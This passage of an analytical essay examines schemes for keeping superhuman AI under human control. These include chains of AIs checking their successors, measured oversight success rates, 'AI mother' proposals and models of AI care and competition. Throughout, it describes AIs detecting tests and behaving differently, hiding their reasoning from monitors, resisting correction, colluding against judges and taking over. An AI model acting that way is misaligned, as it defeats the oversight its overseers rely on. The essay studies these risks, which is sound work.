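The plan has large drawbacks, which LessWrong's entry on it describes. Checking at each level would slow development, and anyone who had to start again would have to go back to an AI that humans could comprehend. The chain would also learn only from present human values, so Armstrong doubts that it would produce anything near the best possible future. A chain started in 1750 might have carefully preserved the view that slavery was acceptable. Armstrong accepts these drawbacks because he wants a future that is very good and doesn't kill everyone, even if it isn't the best one.

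Armstrong devoted a section of his paper to ways it could be wrong, and asked readers of his summary to suggest more. In the summary, he concedes that the method is "political", because the outcome depends on what humans decide along the way and how they decide it. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping that humans in general will keep a say, because whoever instructs the first AI has authority over the chain, and that could be one company or one dictator. Armstrong worries less that AI might have a natural ceiling, since the chain would stop there without a catastrophe.

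### How errors add up

Every link has to hold, because an unsound AI can approve unsound successors. If each link holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of *n* links holds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for ten links and 0.37 for a hundred. For a hundred links to hold with probability 0.90, each could have only about a 1 in 950 chance of failing.

Assuming a constant error rate is probably too optimistic, since later AIs may be harder to check. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and grows by a tenth at each link, a chain of 20 links has a 56 per cent chance of holding, compared with 82 per cent at a constant rate. Humans could measure the error rate only at the early links, where they can still tell whether a check gave the right answer.

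Errors that occur together can make a chain more reliable than independent errors would. If all hundred links shared a single weakness, and nothing else could go wrong, either every link would fail or none would, so the chain would hold with probability 0.99 rather than 0.37. Shared weaknesses do harm by making repeated checks less useful.

Suppose that one new AI in ten is unsound and that a check misses a tenth of the unsound ones. Each link in the chain then fails 1 per cent of the time. Three independent checks would miss one unsound AI in a thousand, so each link would fail once in 10,000 times and a chain of a hundred links would hold with probability 0.99. But if half of the unsound AIs that each check misses would be missed by every check, the three together still miss about 5 per cent of unsound AIs. The chain then holds with probability 0.61, and a fourth or fifth check would hardly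 change that.

Extra checks also reject more sound AIs. If each check wrongly fails one sound AI in twenty, three checks will fail about one in seven, making Armstrong's slow process even slower.

Every checker in the chain may miss the same problem, because an AI that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass many tests as easily as one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it.

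Goals can also drift without any AI in the chain failing its check. Suppose each AI's goals differ from its maker's by one unit, which is too little for the maker to notice. After a hundred links, differences in random directions would typically add up to about 10 units, but differences in the same direction would add up to 100. The differences might well all be in the same direction if a developer used the same flawed training method every time. The obvious remedy is to compare each new AI with the first one as well as with its maker, though the first AI may understand too little of the new one to make the comparison.

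### Measuring how well weaker AIs oversee stronger ones

Armstrong's chain now has a technical name, nested scalable oversight, and some measurements. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side, the overseer, tried to catch or contain the other, the evader. They matched many pairs of models and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings used the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that the overseer wins is

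1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the evader's rating minus the overseer's. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general capability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A general gap of 400 points means that the stronger model would win about ten votes in eleven.

From the fitted lines they estimated how often a chain would succeed across a 400-point gap if it used the best number of steps.

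| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Whose skill rose faster with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer's |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer's |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Evader's |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseer's |

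The figure for debate is much higher than the others but close to the 50 per cent that a judge would get by tossing a coin. By comparison, American nuclear regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. The success rates fall further as the gap widens, and a superhuman AI would presumably be more than 400 points ahead of the people at the bottom of the chain.

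More links do not always help. Each extra link makes every check easier by narrowing the gap it has to cover, but adds another check that must succeed. In the simplest version of the theory, both sides' skill rises one point for each point of general capability. If *g* is the whole gap, *n* the number of links and *a* the overseer's advantage over an evader of equal capability, the chain succeeds with probability

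[1/(1 + 10^((*g*/*n* − *a*)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage | One link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Armstrong's small steps therefore help only if checking is easier than evading for AIs of the same ability. If the checker's advantage and the gap in ability are both 1,000 points, a single step succeeds half the time and a chain of six succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. In Backdoor Code, where the evader's skill rose faster than the checker's, two steps worked best for a middle range of gaps and one step worked best for larger gaps. In the other three games, the best number of steps grew with the gap.

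Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated how whole chains would perform. They warn that in practice one step may affect the next, which could make errors grow or shrink. The evaders were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, which is very different from a real attempt to escape. The percentages could be far too low or too high for a real AI, but the finding that the best number of steps depends on who has the advantage should be more reliable, since it follows from the arithmetic.

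Engels and colleagues also consider repeating the whole process at regular intervals. If each round has a chance *p* of ending in permanent loss of control, the number of rounds before control is as likely lost as kept is

ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*).

If each new chain carried a 1 per cent risk that humans would lose control, they would have an even chance of keeping it through 69 chains. That would be 69 years at one chain a year, but less than six years at one a month. Building new AIs less often would therefore protect humans as surely as checking them better.

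A weak overseer that trains a stronger AI, rather than just watching it, may not need to be right about everything. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the model that produced the labels. This was apparently because GPT-4 could already do the tasks and the labels only had to show what people wanted. The same approach worked much less well for training GPT-4 to predict which answers people would prefer, which is closer to what a chain would require.

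In a follow-up, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weak teacher when the two knew different things. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made the same mistakes they did, and different models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capability rose. This is a problem for Armstrong's version of the chain, in which every AI is an improved copy of the one before. Checkers from several developers would probably share fewer blind spots, though the trend suggests that they too are becoming less independent.

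### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks humans would lose control of superintelligent AI even if every check in the chain worked. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful control as humans' ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who runs at a fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten working weeks, and a one-hour meeting takes up more than a working week of everyone else's time.

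This can go wrong even if the staff are loyal. In Clark's (2025) retelling of the story in *Import AI 435*, they develop well-meaning ways to work around the chief executive because the company cannot keep stopping for one person. The chief executive keeps the title, but more and more decisions go through without them.

A chain partly answers this, because nobody in it has to supervise anyone much faster than themselves. With six links, each AI could be about twice as fast as the one below it, and the top AI would still run at more than fifty times human speed. But humans would have no more time for checking than before. If each rank passed one decision in ten down to the rank below, humans would see only one in a million, chosen by the AIs.

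Whether that amounts to losing control depends on what humans need to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people may keep meaningful authority by setting the objectives, the limits and the procedures for intervening, without approving each action. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) similarly distinguishes control, which operates before or during an action, from oversight, which sets policy or reviews what has happened. Humans at the bottom of a long chain could at best have oversight. They could still have a substantial say, provided that the AIs told them the truth and carried out their decisions.

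In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compared a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He supports this with the law of requisite variety, from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, which he summarises roughly as saying that a controller needs as many dials as the system it controls has ways to vary. But a controller needs to match only the variation it cares about. A taxi passenger decides where the car goes without controlling the engine, however complicated the engine is. The fern can't control General Motors because, unlike a human, it can't state a goal.

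Humans do have to recognise whether the outcome is the one they wanted, and Aguirre's case is stronger on this point. He points out that people who take advice from a far more capable system cannot follow its reasons. Even if the system explained them, it might have produced an equally convincing case for the opposite decision. Armstrong needs humans to judge the predicted consequences of a choice, so the prediction has to be honest, and only other AIs in the chain can check it.

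Aguirre says AI companies are already planning something like a chain, in which each model helps to align the next, all the way to superintelligence. He says this arguably assumes what it sets out to prove. The reasoning resembles mathematical induction, in which one proves the first case and then proves that each case leads to the next. Induction isn't circular, but both parts need support. Aguirre allows that AI at roughly human level might be manageable, as clever people more or less are, which makes the first case fairly plausible. The second part has to hold at levels where no human can examine it, and nobody has shown that it does.

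Competition makes it harder to keep a slow human in the chain, just as it would push out the biological part of a merged mind. In his Hyperdimensional essay *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball argues that a company's owners will have a strong reason to give up control once human involvement only slows the company down. A chain is especially exposed to this pressure because each link adds a delay.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak believes humans can still keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Trustworthy AIs would stay far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones to keep them from becoming dangerous. Barak does not think the current path leads to this, and thezvi objects that even a better path would need a cap on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to set. Armstrong's plan needs the same cap because it works only if everyone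 waits for the checks.

### When laypeople direct experts

People who know less already give orders to people who know more, and Aguirre's argument should be able to explain why this often works. Company directors, for example, usually know less about the business than the chief executive, whom they can dismiss. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that directors will restrain even a star chief executive if they expect the harm to exceed the value of that person's unique contribution. It also finds that a star's power tends to disappear when investors lose faith in them.

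The same article lists the boards of Uber and WeWork among those that failed. Ivey Business Journal's *Governing CEOs Amid Disruption* describes how WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, had shares with extra votes and a loyal board. He still stepped down as chief executive in September 2019, after investors balked at buying shares in the company. Investors had power over him because they could put their money elsewhere, even if they didn't understand office leasing better than he did. Humans would have no such power over an AI that needed nothing from them. If the AI were as valuable as its makers hope, directors might also never think the harm outweighed the benefit.

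A judge with no medical training can decide a malpractice case because doctors on each side have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who had not read it picked the right one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. This is much better than the estimate for debate in Engels and colleagues' chain, where the judges were weaker models and the questions were different. Both experiments depend on the debaters really opposing each other. Two advanced AIs might agree to deceive the judge, and a judge who understood neither would have trouble noticing.

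*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving AIs duties like those of professional advisers, who must be loyal to their clients, explain what they are doing and obtain informed consent for important decisions. Human advisers fulfil these duties partly because another professional can review their work and a court can punish them. If no human could review an AI's advice, the client would have to ask another AI to review it.

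Elected leaders direct soldiers and officials who know far more about their work than the leaders do. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, despite his fame, and MacArthur complied. Other generals were ready to replace him, and the troops would have obeyed them. Ten years later, President Kennedy approved the Central Intelligence Agency's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. He had been unable to judge the plan beforehand, but he replaced the agency's director after the landing failed within three days. Dismissal after a failure is a poor safeguard against a superhuman AI, because its first serious failure might leave nobody able to dismiss it.

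Armed subordinates have sometimes turned on their rulers. The Mamluks were enslaved soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt bought young and raised to be loyal. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took power, which they held for more than 250 years. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a large enough advantage makes formal checks practically irrelevant. The Mamluks' advantage was military, and no other force in Egypt was strong enough to stop them.

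Truman, the judge and WeWork's investors could all rely on other people, about as able and as fast as the expert, to expose the expert or take over the job. A chain could offer something similar if each rank had several AIs from different developers. The AIs just below the top might have their own reason to keep watch, if they feared a more capable successor as much as humans do. If the top AI refused an order, humans would need these slightly weaker AIs to stop it. Many of them together might stop a single AI, but the top AI could also run in many copies, each a little more capable than any AI sent to stop it.

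## Humans looked after by an AI that cares about them

An AI that humans could no longer check or replace might still treat them well if it cared about them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks only such care would keep people safe below a superhuman AI. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that companies were building the wrong thing. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

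### The mother and the baby

Hinton expects any clever AI agent to acquire the aims of staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost every other aim. He looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes him as finding only one, "a mother being controlled by her baby." Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton concluded people should take the baby's role rather than try to dominate such an agent.

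Hinton overstates the baby's power when he says that it controls its mother. Its cry can get her out of bed, but she decides what to do next, and she will give it medicine that it spits out. The baby has influence because she cares about it, but it has no authority. Voters and shareholders also direct people who know more than they do, so the mother and baby are not the only case. But voters and shareholders rely on courts and rivals, which Hinton assumes would be little use against a superhuman AI, while a mother looks after her baby even when nobody is making her do it.

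Harrison Dupré objects that mothers have no automatic maternal instinct. Many women do not bond with their baby at once, and the attachment often grows with time. This objection applies more to Hinton's choice of words than to his proposal, which requires only that some minds care strongly about weaker ones, but it suggests that engineers will not find a simple mechanism to copy. Parents' care also has limits. In nineteenth-century Milan, parents left a large share of newborn babies at the city's foundling hospital, often because they could not afford to keep them. Unlike babies, who grow up, humans would depend on the AI permanently.

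Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She wants AI to preserve people's dignity and their ability to decide for themselves, and she said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Her objection would apply even if Hinton's AI worked perfectly, because it concerns how people would live under that AI.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of one of LeCun's own ideas. LeCun would build AI that could pursue only the objectives people gave it, within fixed guardrails. These guardrails, which he compared to animal instincts, would include submission to humans and empathy. Mohseni reports that LeCun expects AI to stay subservient however intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals.

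Hinton and LeCun differ over what happens once an AI can change itself. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports a talk that Hinton gave in Tenerife in October 2026. Hinton said that a mother might want to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that could edit its own code should likewise want to keep its concern for people. This reasoning is sound if care for people is one of the standards by which the AI judges changes to itself. It fails if care is just an urge that gets in the AI's way, like a craving for cigarettes that a smoker would gladly lose. A guardrail that the AI did not value would be more like the craving.

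Hinton does not claim to know how to build such AI. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him as calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far", and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for it. In Tenerife he also worried that an AI could be kind only when it noticed it was being tested. He called this the Volkswagen effect, after the company's cars that ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Four days before that talk, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, so he evidently does not rely on motherly care alone.

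He reminded his audience in Tenerife that people deny chickens rights because they think they are cleverer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) adds that he questioned whether intelligence should decide who has more rights, since humans may no longer be the most intelligent. The example also raises a concern about his own proposal, because many devoted mothers eat chicken. An AI could likewise be capable of deep concern and feel none for humans.

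### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Unlike a mother caring for her baby, an AI might not have to give up much to care for humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong that an AI that had taken over might spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly. That year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent, so he expected about half of takeovers to leave most people alive.

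His reason is that an AI that controlled the solar system could leave people enough to live on and lose almost nothing. If it had many motives, some picked up from human examples, a little concern for people might well be among them.

The price in sunlight is easy to work out. From the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6,400 km at a distance *D* of about 150 million km. The fraction of the Sun's light that falls on it is

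π*R*² / 4π*D*² = *R*² / 4*D*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. This is the light that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his 2024 essay, compared to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, to show that a low price does not give anyone a reason to pay it. Christiano can agree, because slight kindness would be such a reason. Arnault would not give $77 to everyone who asked, but he would surely give it to a friend who needed it to stay alive. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI would have even that much concern for people, and about what exactly it would be concerned with.

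Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that a superhuman AI would care about humans. They think humans became kind because their ancestors lived in small groups among relatives and needed one another. Training an AI to do useful work does not repeat that history. They also think that if an AI did care about something to do with humans, it would probably be something slightly different from what humans want for themselves. Similarly, people who were fond of dogs bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

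An AI that cares only slightly about humans may also do only the minimum that satisfies that concern. If it has a weak preference for humans to exist, it could keep a few hundred of them in a habitat, or store their genomes, and use the rest of the planet. Christiano's argument works best if the AI cares slightly about what people themselves want, because most people would not want either outcome.

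People's treatment of gorillas offers some support to both sides. In the Virunga Mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas had fallen to about 250 by 1981, largely because people hunted them and cleared their forest. By 2016 it had recovered to about 600 because guards and vets protected them, at a cost that is tiny compared with the world economy. Slight kindness was enough in the end, but it almost came too late, and it was helped by money from tourists, who pay well to see gorillas.

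Sunlight may be the human need that an AI could most easily meet. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up a large share of it by leaving Earth alone. The AI would also start out on Earth, where its first factories and power stations would compete with people for land and cooling water. And living humans might build a second superhuman AI, which the first would have some reason to prevent. An AI that already had the rest of the solar system would give up much less by sparing humans than one still trying to get it.

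### How much care a fully independent AI would need

Mohseni's model produces much larger numbers than Christiano's. In one case, the AI needs no human help, so its independence θ is 1, and a fight poses no risk to it. It gives human welfare a weight α and its own output a weight 1 − α. It gets κ units of output from each unit of resources, where κ is its capability.

To get back to their pre-AI baseline, humans need the share *x*ₕ. The AI loses κ*x*ₕ of output by leaving them that much, and humans gain their baseline welfare, which is 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.632. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

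α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κ*x*ₕ,

which rearranges to

α > κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + 0.632).

Offering humans more than *x*ₕ would not lower the requirement, because each further unit takes as much from the AI as the last and benefits humans less. The bound therefore holds however well humans bargain. It is only a minimum, because an AI that could dictate terms would choose the share it liked best, and it would choose at least *x*ₕ only if it thought the last bit of that share worth giving, not just the share as a whole. The table uses a needed share of 0.1 in its first two columns of results. In the last column, human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, so the needed share shrinks to 1/κ.

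| AI capability κ | Minimum care, needed share 0.1 | Care needed if the AI dictates terms, needed share 0.1 | Minimum care, needed share 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.61 |

These weights depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so 0.94 is not an absolute measure of how much the AI cares about humans. The important result is that the weight must rise with capability. At a capability of 10, the AI must value a unit of human welfare 1.6 times as much as a unit of its own output, and at 100, 16 times as much. If the needed share stays fixed, this ratio must rise tenfold whenever capability does, and α approaches 1.

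In the last column, the total output that the AI loses by supporting humans does not rise. An AI that is ten times as productive loses ten times as much output on each unit of resources it leaves to humans, but humans then need only a tenth as many units. This would be very good for humans if it lasted, but their need for land and energy can shrink only so far.

The rising requirement also depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans at their baseline. More resources help with most open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An AI that only wanted to run one laboratory well would gain little from resources beyond what the laboratory needed. In Mohseni's wider test, 42 per cent of the combinations of values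 required a weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't grow. The exact percentage again depends on the ranges he chose.

Christiano and Mohseni could both be right, because their numbers fit different AIs. Suppose an AI owns all of the Sun's light and gains equally from each doubling of its resources, so its payoff is the logarithm of what it has. Giving up Earth's light would lower that payoff by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With human welfare still at 0.632, the AI would give up the light if it put a weight of seven parts in ten billion on that welfare. Now suppose its payoff is the number of paperclips it makes, and Earth's light would make 10 units of them. The weight would then have to be 0.94, even if the AI owned a million more stars, because it would still lose the same number of paperclips. The fact that humans would use only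 a tiny fraction of an AI's resources is therefore reassuring only if the AI values additional resources less as it grows richer.

Mohseni also considers an AI that cares about an imperfect stand-in for human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. If only half of what it cares about follows real welfare and the rest never changes, a nominal weight of 0.94 has the effect of a weight of about 0.89, which is too little at a capability of 100. The model probably understates the danger that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, because it assumes the mistaken half is harmless. An AI that cared about reported satisfaction could raise it by altering the people who report it.

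### Whether care survives copying and competition

Caring for humans costs an AI resources that an uncaring rival keeps. If AIs that keep more resources make more copies of themselves, care could disappear even though no individual AI ever stopped caring. In Mohseni's model of this process, caring AIs leave humans a share *x*ₐ and uncaring ones leave nothing. Monitors catch an uncaring AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Uncaring AIs spread if

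σ*q* < *x*ₐ.

Suppose caring AIs give humans a tenth of their resources, and an uncaring AI loses half of its own if it is caught. If monitors catch 30 per cent of uncaring AIs, the average penalty is 15 per cent, so caring AIs do better and uncaring ones die out. If monitors catch only 15 per cent, the average penalty is 7.5 per cent and uncaring AIs spread. Mohseni's equation implies they would take about 180 periods to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it, or about 46 if nobody punished them. A period could be short for software that copies itself.

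If the monitors are AIs from the same population, uncaring AIs weaken the monitoring as they spread. The population then has a tipping point at

1 − *x*ₐ/(σ*q*₀),

where *q*₀ is the chance of being caught when every AI still cares. In the example with a 30 per cent chance, uncaring AIs die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, which gets harder once AIs are the only ones able to do the watching.

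Uncaring AIs would also spread more slowly if looking after humans took few resources. If caring AIs gave up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of what they control, uncaring ones would take about ten billion periods to grow from 1 per cent of the total to half, even if nobody punished them. The danger from uncaring AIs is greatest early on, when looking after people uses a large part of what AIs control.

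Hinton expects caring AIs to protect humans from uncaring ones, BetaKit reports. Mohseni is less hopeful. When several AIs care about people, each would rather another AI supported them. If even one AI with resources cares too little, it keeps the resources that the others give to humans, outgrows them, and eventually brings the human share down to the baseline or below. But the AIs in this part of his model can only give. A mother would also fight for her child, and caring AIs could likewise stop the decline by disarming uncaring ones while the caring AIs still had the advantage.

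Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, found a way for competition to favour AIs that help people. Their AIs belong to lineages that share software and infrastructure, so one failure can strike a whole lineage. Each AI either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans or spends everything on copying itself. After a failure, humans repair some of the AIs and try to choose those that helped. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth slightly in normal times but improves its recovery after a failure. Lineages that help outgrow the others over time, so the AIs don't have to plan this or care about anyone in the usual sense.

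Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation of AIs, *s* the chance that humans judge an AI correctly, and *a* the AIs' ability to repair themselves as a fraction of humans' ability to repair them. If repair is all that humans offer, the share of AIs that selection leaves helping people is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it is more than one. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a service that costs a tenth of an AI's resources, the result is as follows.

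| How well humans judge AIs | AIs' own repair ability, relative to humans' | Share of AIs that help |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 20% |
| Perfectly | 0.1 | 10% |
| Perfectly | 0.21 or more | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time | 0 | 8% |
| Right 85% of the time | 0 | 0% |

The arrangement therefore ends once AIs can do a little of their own repair, long before they can repair themselves as well as humans can. AIs may also become less dependent on humans without getting better at repair, because as their numbers grow, they have to share the same human repairers.

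Some help might not be enough for humans to survive either. Suppose an unhelpful AI harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them. Once AIs vastly outnumber people, roughly half of the AIs have to be helpful for the human population to survive, unless it would grow quickly on its own. AIs that could keep multiplying without humans would then drive them to extinction even while a tenth of the AIs were still helping. AIs that could not repair themselves at all would never quite drive humans to extinction, because their own numbers would collapse as the humans who repaired them disappeared. Between these extremes, chance can determine the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, Lo and Zhao found that humans reached safety within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases, depending only on when the failures happened.

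Humans do much better in the model if they reward helpful AIs in normal times as well. Selection favours helping all the time once the reward, multiplied by 2*s* − 1, makes up for the output an AI loses by helping. If humans judge correctly nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9), a reward worth an eighth of an AI's normal output is enough to make up for a service that uses a tenth of it. Lo and Zhao worry that people will leave the work of judging AIs to others, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. They treat careful and careless judges as inherited types that compete over human generations, which makes the problem look harder than it is, because a government could tax everyone and hire inspectors.

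In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI development is better compared to the domestication of animals than to natural selection. Dogs have evolved for thousands of years, but most are friendly because people chose which ones bred and killed those that attacked humans. An animal is domestic when humans control its reproduction, and humans still decide which AIs to develop and release. Customers want safe and agreeable AIs, and some complain that companies have made them too bland. Boudry agrees that letting robots fight for survival until only the fiercest were left would be a terrible idea, but he sees no sign that anyone is doing so.

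This describes the present well, and Mohseni can accept it, because a company that retires a badly behaved model imposes the kind of penalty his condition requires. But it may not stay accurate. Dog breeders were always cleverer than their dogs. Boudry also quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder can select only for external and visible characteristics. A dog cannot pretend to be tame for years so that it will be allowed to breed, but an AI might learn to look tame during tests. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and carried on with it.

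Lo and Zhao also show that harsher penalties can make this worse. An AI facing a mild penalty may not change, and one facing a very severe penalty may gain more by faking good behaviour or escaping inspection than by behaving well. Only penalties in between favour real help. If people stop controlling which AIs multiply, the traits they bred into those AIs begin to disappear unless they still help the AIs multiply. Similarly, feral cats soon stop tolerating people, even though their recent ancestors were pets.

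### The pets of kind owners

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2024) that a superhuman AI would be a disaster even if it cared about people permanently, because they would no longer be free.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination. For Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with him at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose owner never gives an order can do as he likes all day, but he knows the owner could start giving orders tomorrow, so he will probably watch the owner's moods and try to stay in favour. Pettit thinks the more familiar view, that I am free to do something if nobody stops me, misses what is wrong with having a kind master. To be free, people must control the terms on which the powerful can interfere with them.

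By this standard, an AI's kindness cannot make humans free, because the AI could overrule any of their choices and only its own character would stop it. Sparrow concludes that people who think such an AI is possible should reconsider building AI at all, instead of looking for ways to make it friendly. Li objects to Hinton on similar grounds, though she expects people to keep AI under human direction. Humans under such an AI would also lack an intermediate role, since it could ignore anything they said.

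Some would regard this as a small loss in exchange for a life without poverty or disease. But people who value a say would need more care from the AI than people who want only to be comfortable. In another of Mohseni's results, humans give some weight to being able to correct the AI. Even an AI with easily satisfied goals has a reason to resist correction, because correction may stop it from achieving them. The better human oversight works, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept it. Suppose humans give control a quarter of the weight and consumption the rest. If the AI expects them to use full control to correct it 10 per cent of the time, and would otherwise achieve its goals completely, its care has to be at least 0.29 for humans to stay above their baseline. If it expects correction half of the time, the figure is 0.67.

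Sparrow would answer that control that an AI merely allows is still a favour. Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised a difficulty for Pettit that also weakens this answer. In any society, enough people acting together could take away anyone's rights. In most countries, the army could seize power next week. If freedom requires that nobody be able to do such things, no human being has ever been free. But if it requires only that they be very unlikely to, an AI that reliably cared about people might leave them as free as they are now. One difference is that soldiers who want to seize power have to persuade many others, any of whom might refuse, while a single AI wouldn't need anyone to join it.

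A better reply is that an AI that cared about people's freedom, and not just their comfort, would want to give up some of its power over them, a motive no other powerful AI would have. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan did something similar in 1998, when he gave his parliament the power to remove him. He later pressed ahead with elections even though many of his subjects said they preferred to be ruled by a king. Yet although he was kind to most Bhutanese, his government had driven out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people a few years before 1998. They had no way to stop him, and most of them spent many years in refugee camps.

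An AI that gave up its office would still be far more capable than everyone else, unlike a king, who becomes an ordinary man when he gives up his throne. To free people in Pettit's sense, the AI would have to put real power where it could not easily take it back, perhaps by dividing its computers among several independent AIs that answered to human courts. If it only promised not to interfere, humans would still live by its permission, like the creatures in Hume's example.

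## Kindness to the weaker when someone stronger may be watching

In Hume's example, the weaker creatures survive only if humans let them, and nobody is stronger than the humans. An AI might be less sure that nothing is stronger than it. If it thinks something stronger might judge it by how it treats humans, it has a selfish reason to treat them well, even if it does not care about them and they have no leverage over it. This claim is supported only by argument, not by empirical evidence.

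### Simulators who may be simulated

The idea appears near the end of *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). A simulation here is a computer program so detailed that conscious people live inside it and take its world for the real one. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied a brain's workings closely enough, perhaps synapse by synapse. The program could leave out parts of the universe, such as the inside of the Earth, and fill in what a microscope shows only when someone looks.

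He estimates that reproducing every thought humans have ever had would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² a second, so it could get through all of human history in a millionth of a second. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become able to build such computers, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that want to simulate people like their ancestors, and *N* the average number of simulations each of these runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then

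*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, then there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and 99 per cent of people are simulated. Since each interested civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations, at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation gets that far, almost none that does is interested, or almost everyone is simulated. Bostrom considers the three roughly equally likely.

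Simulated people might build computers and run simulations of their own, creating many levels of simulation. Simulators would be like gods to the people they simulate, but they might be simulated themselves. Since nobody could be sure they weren't simulated, everyone would have to allow for the possibility that their simulators would reward or punish them. Bostrom concludes that "even the basement civilization may have a reason to behave ethically", where the basement civilization is the one that isn't simulated.

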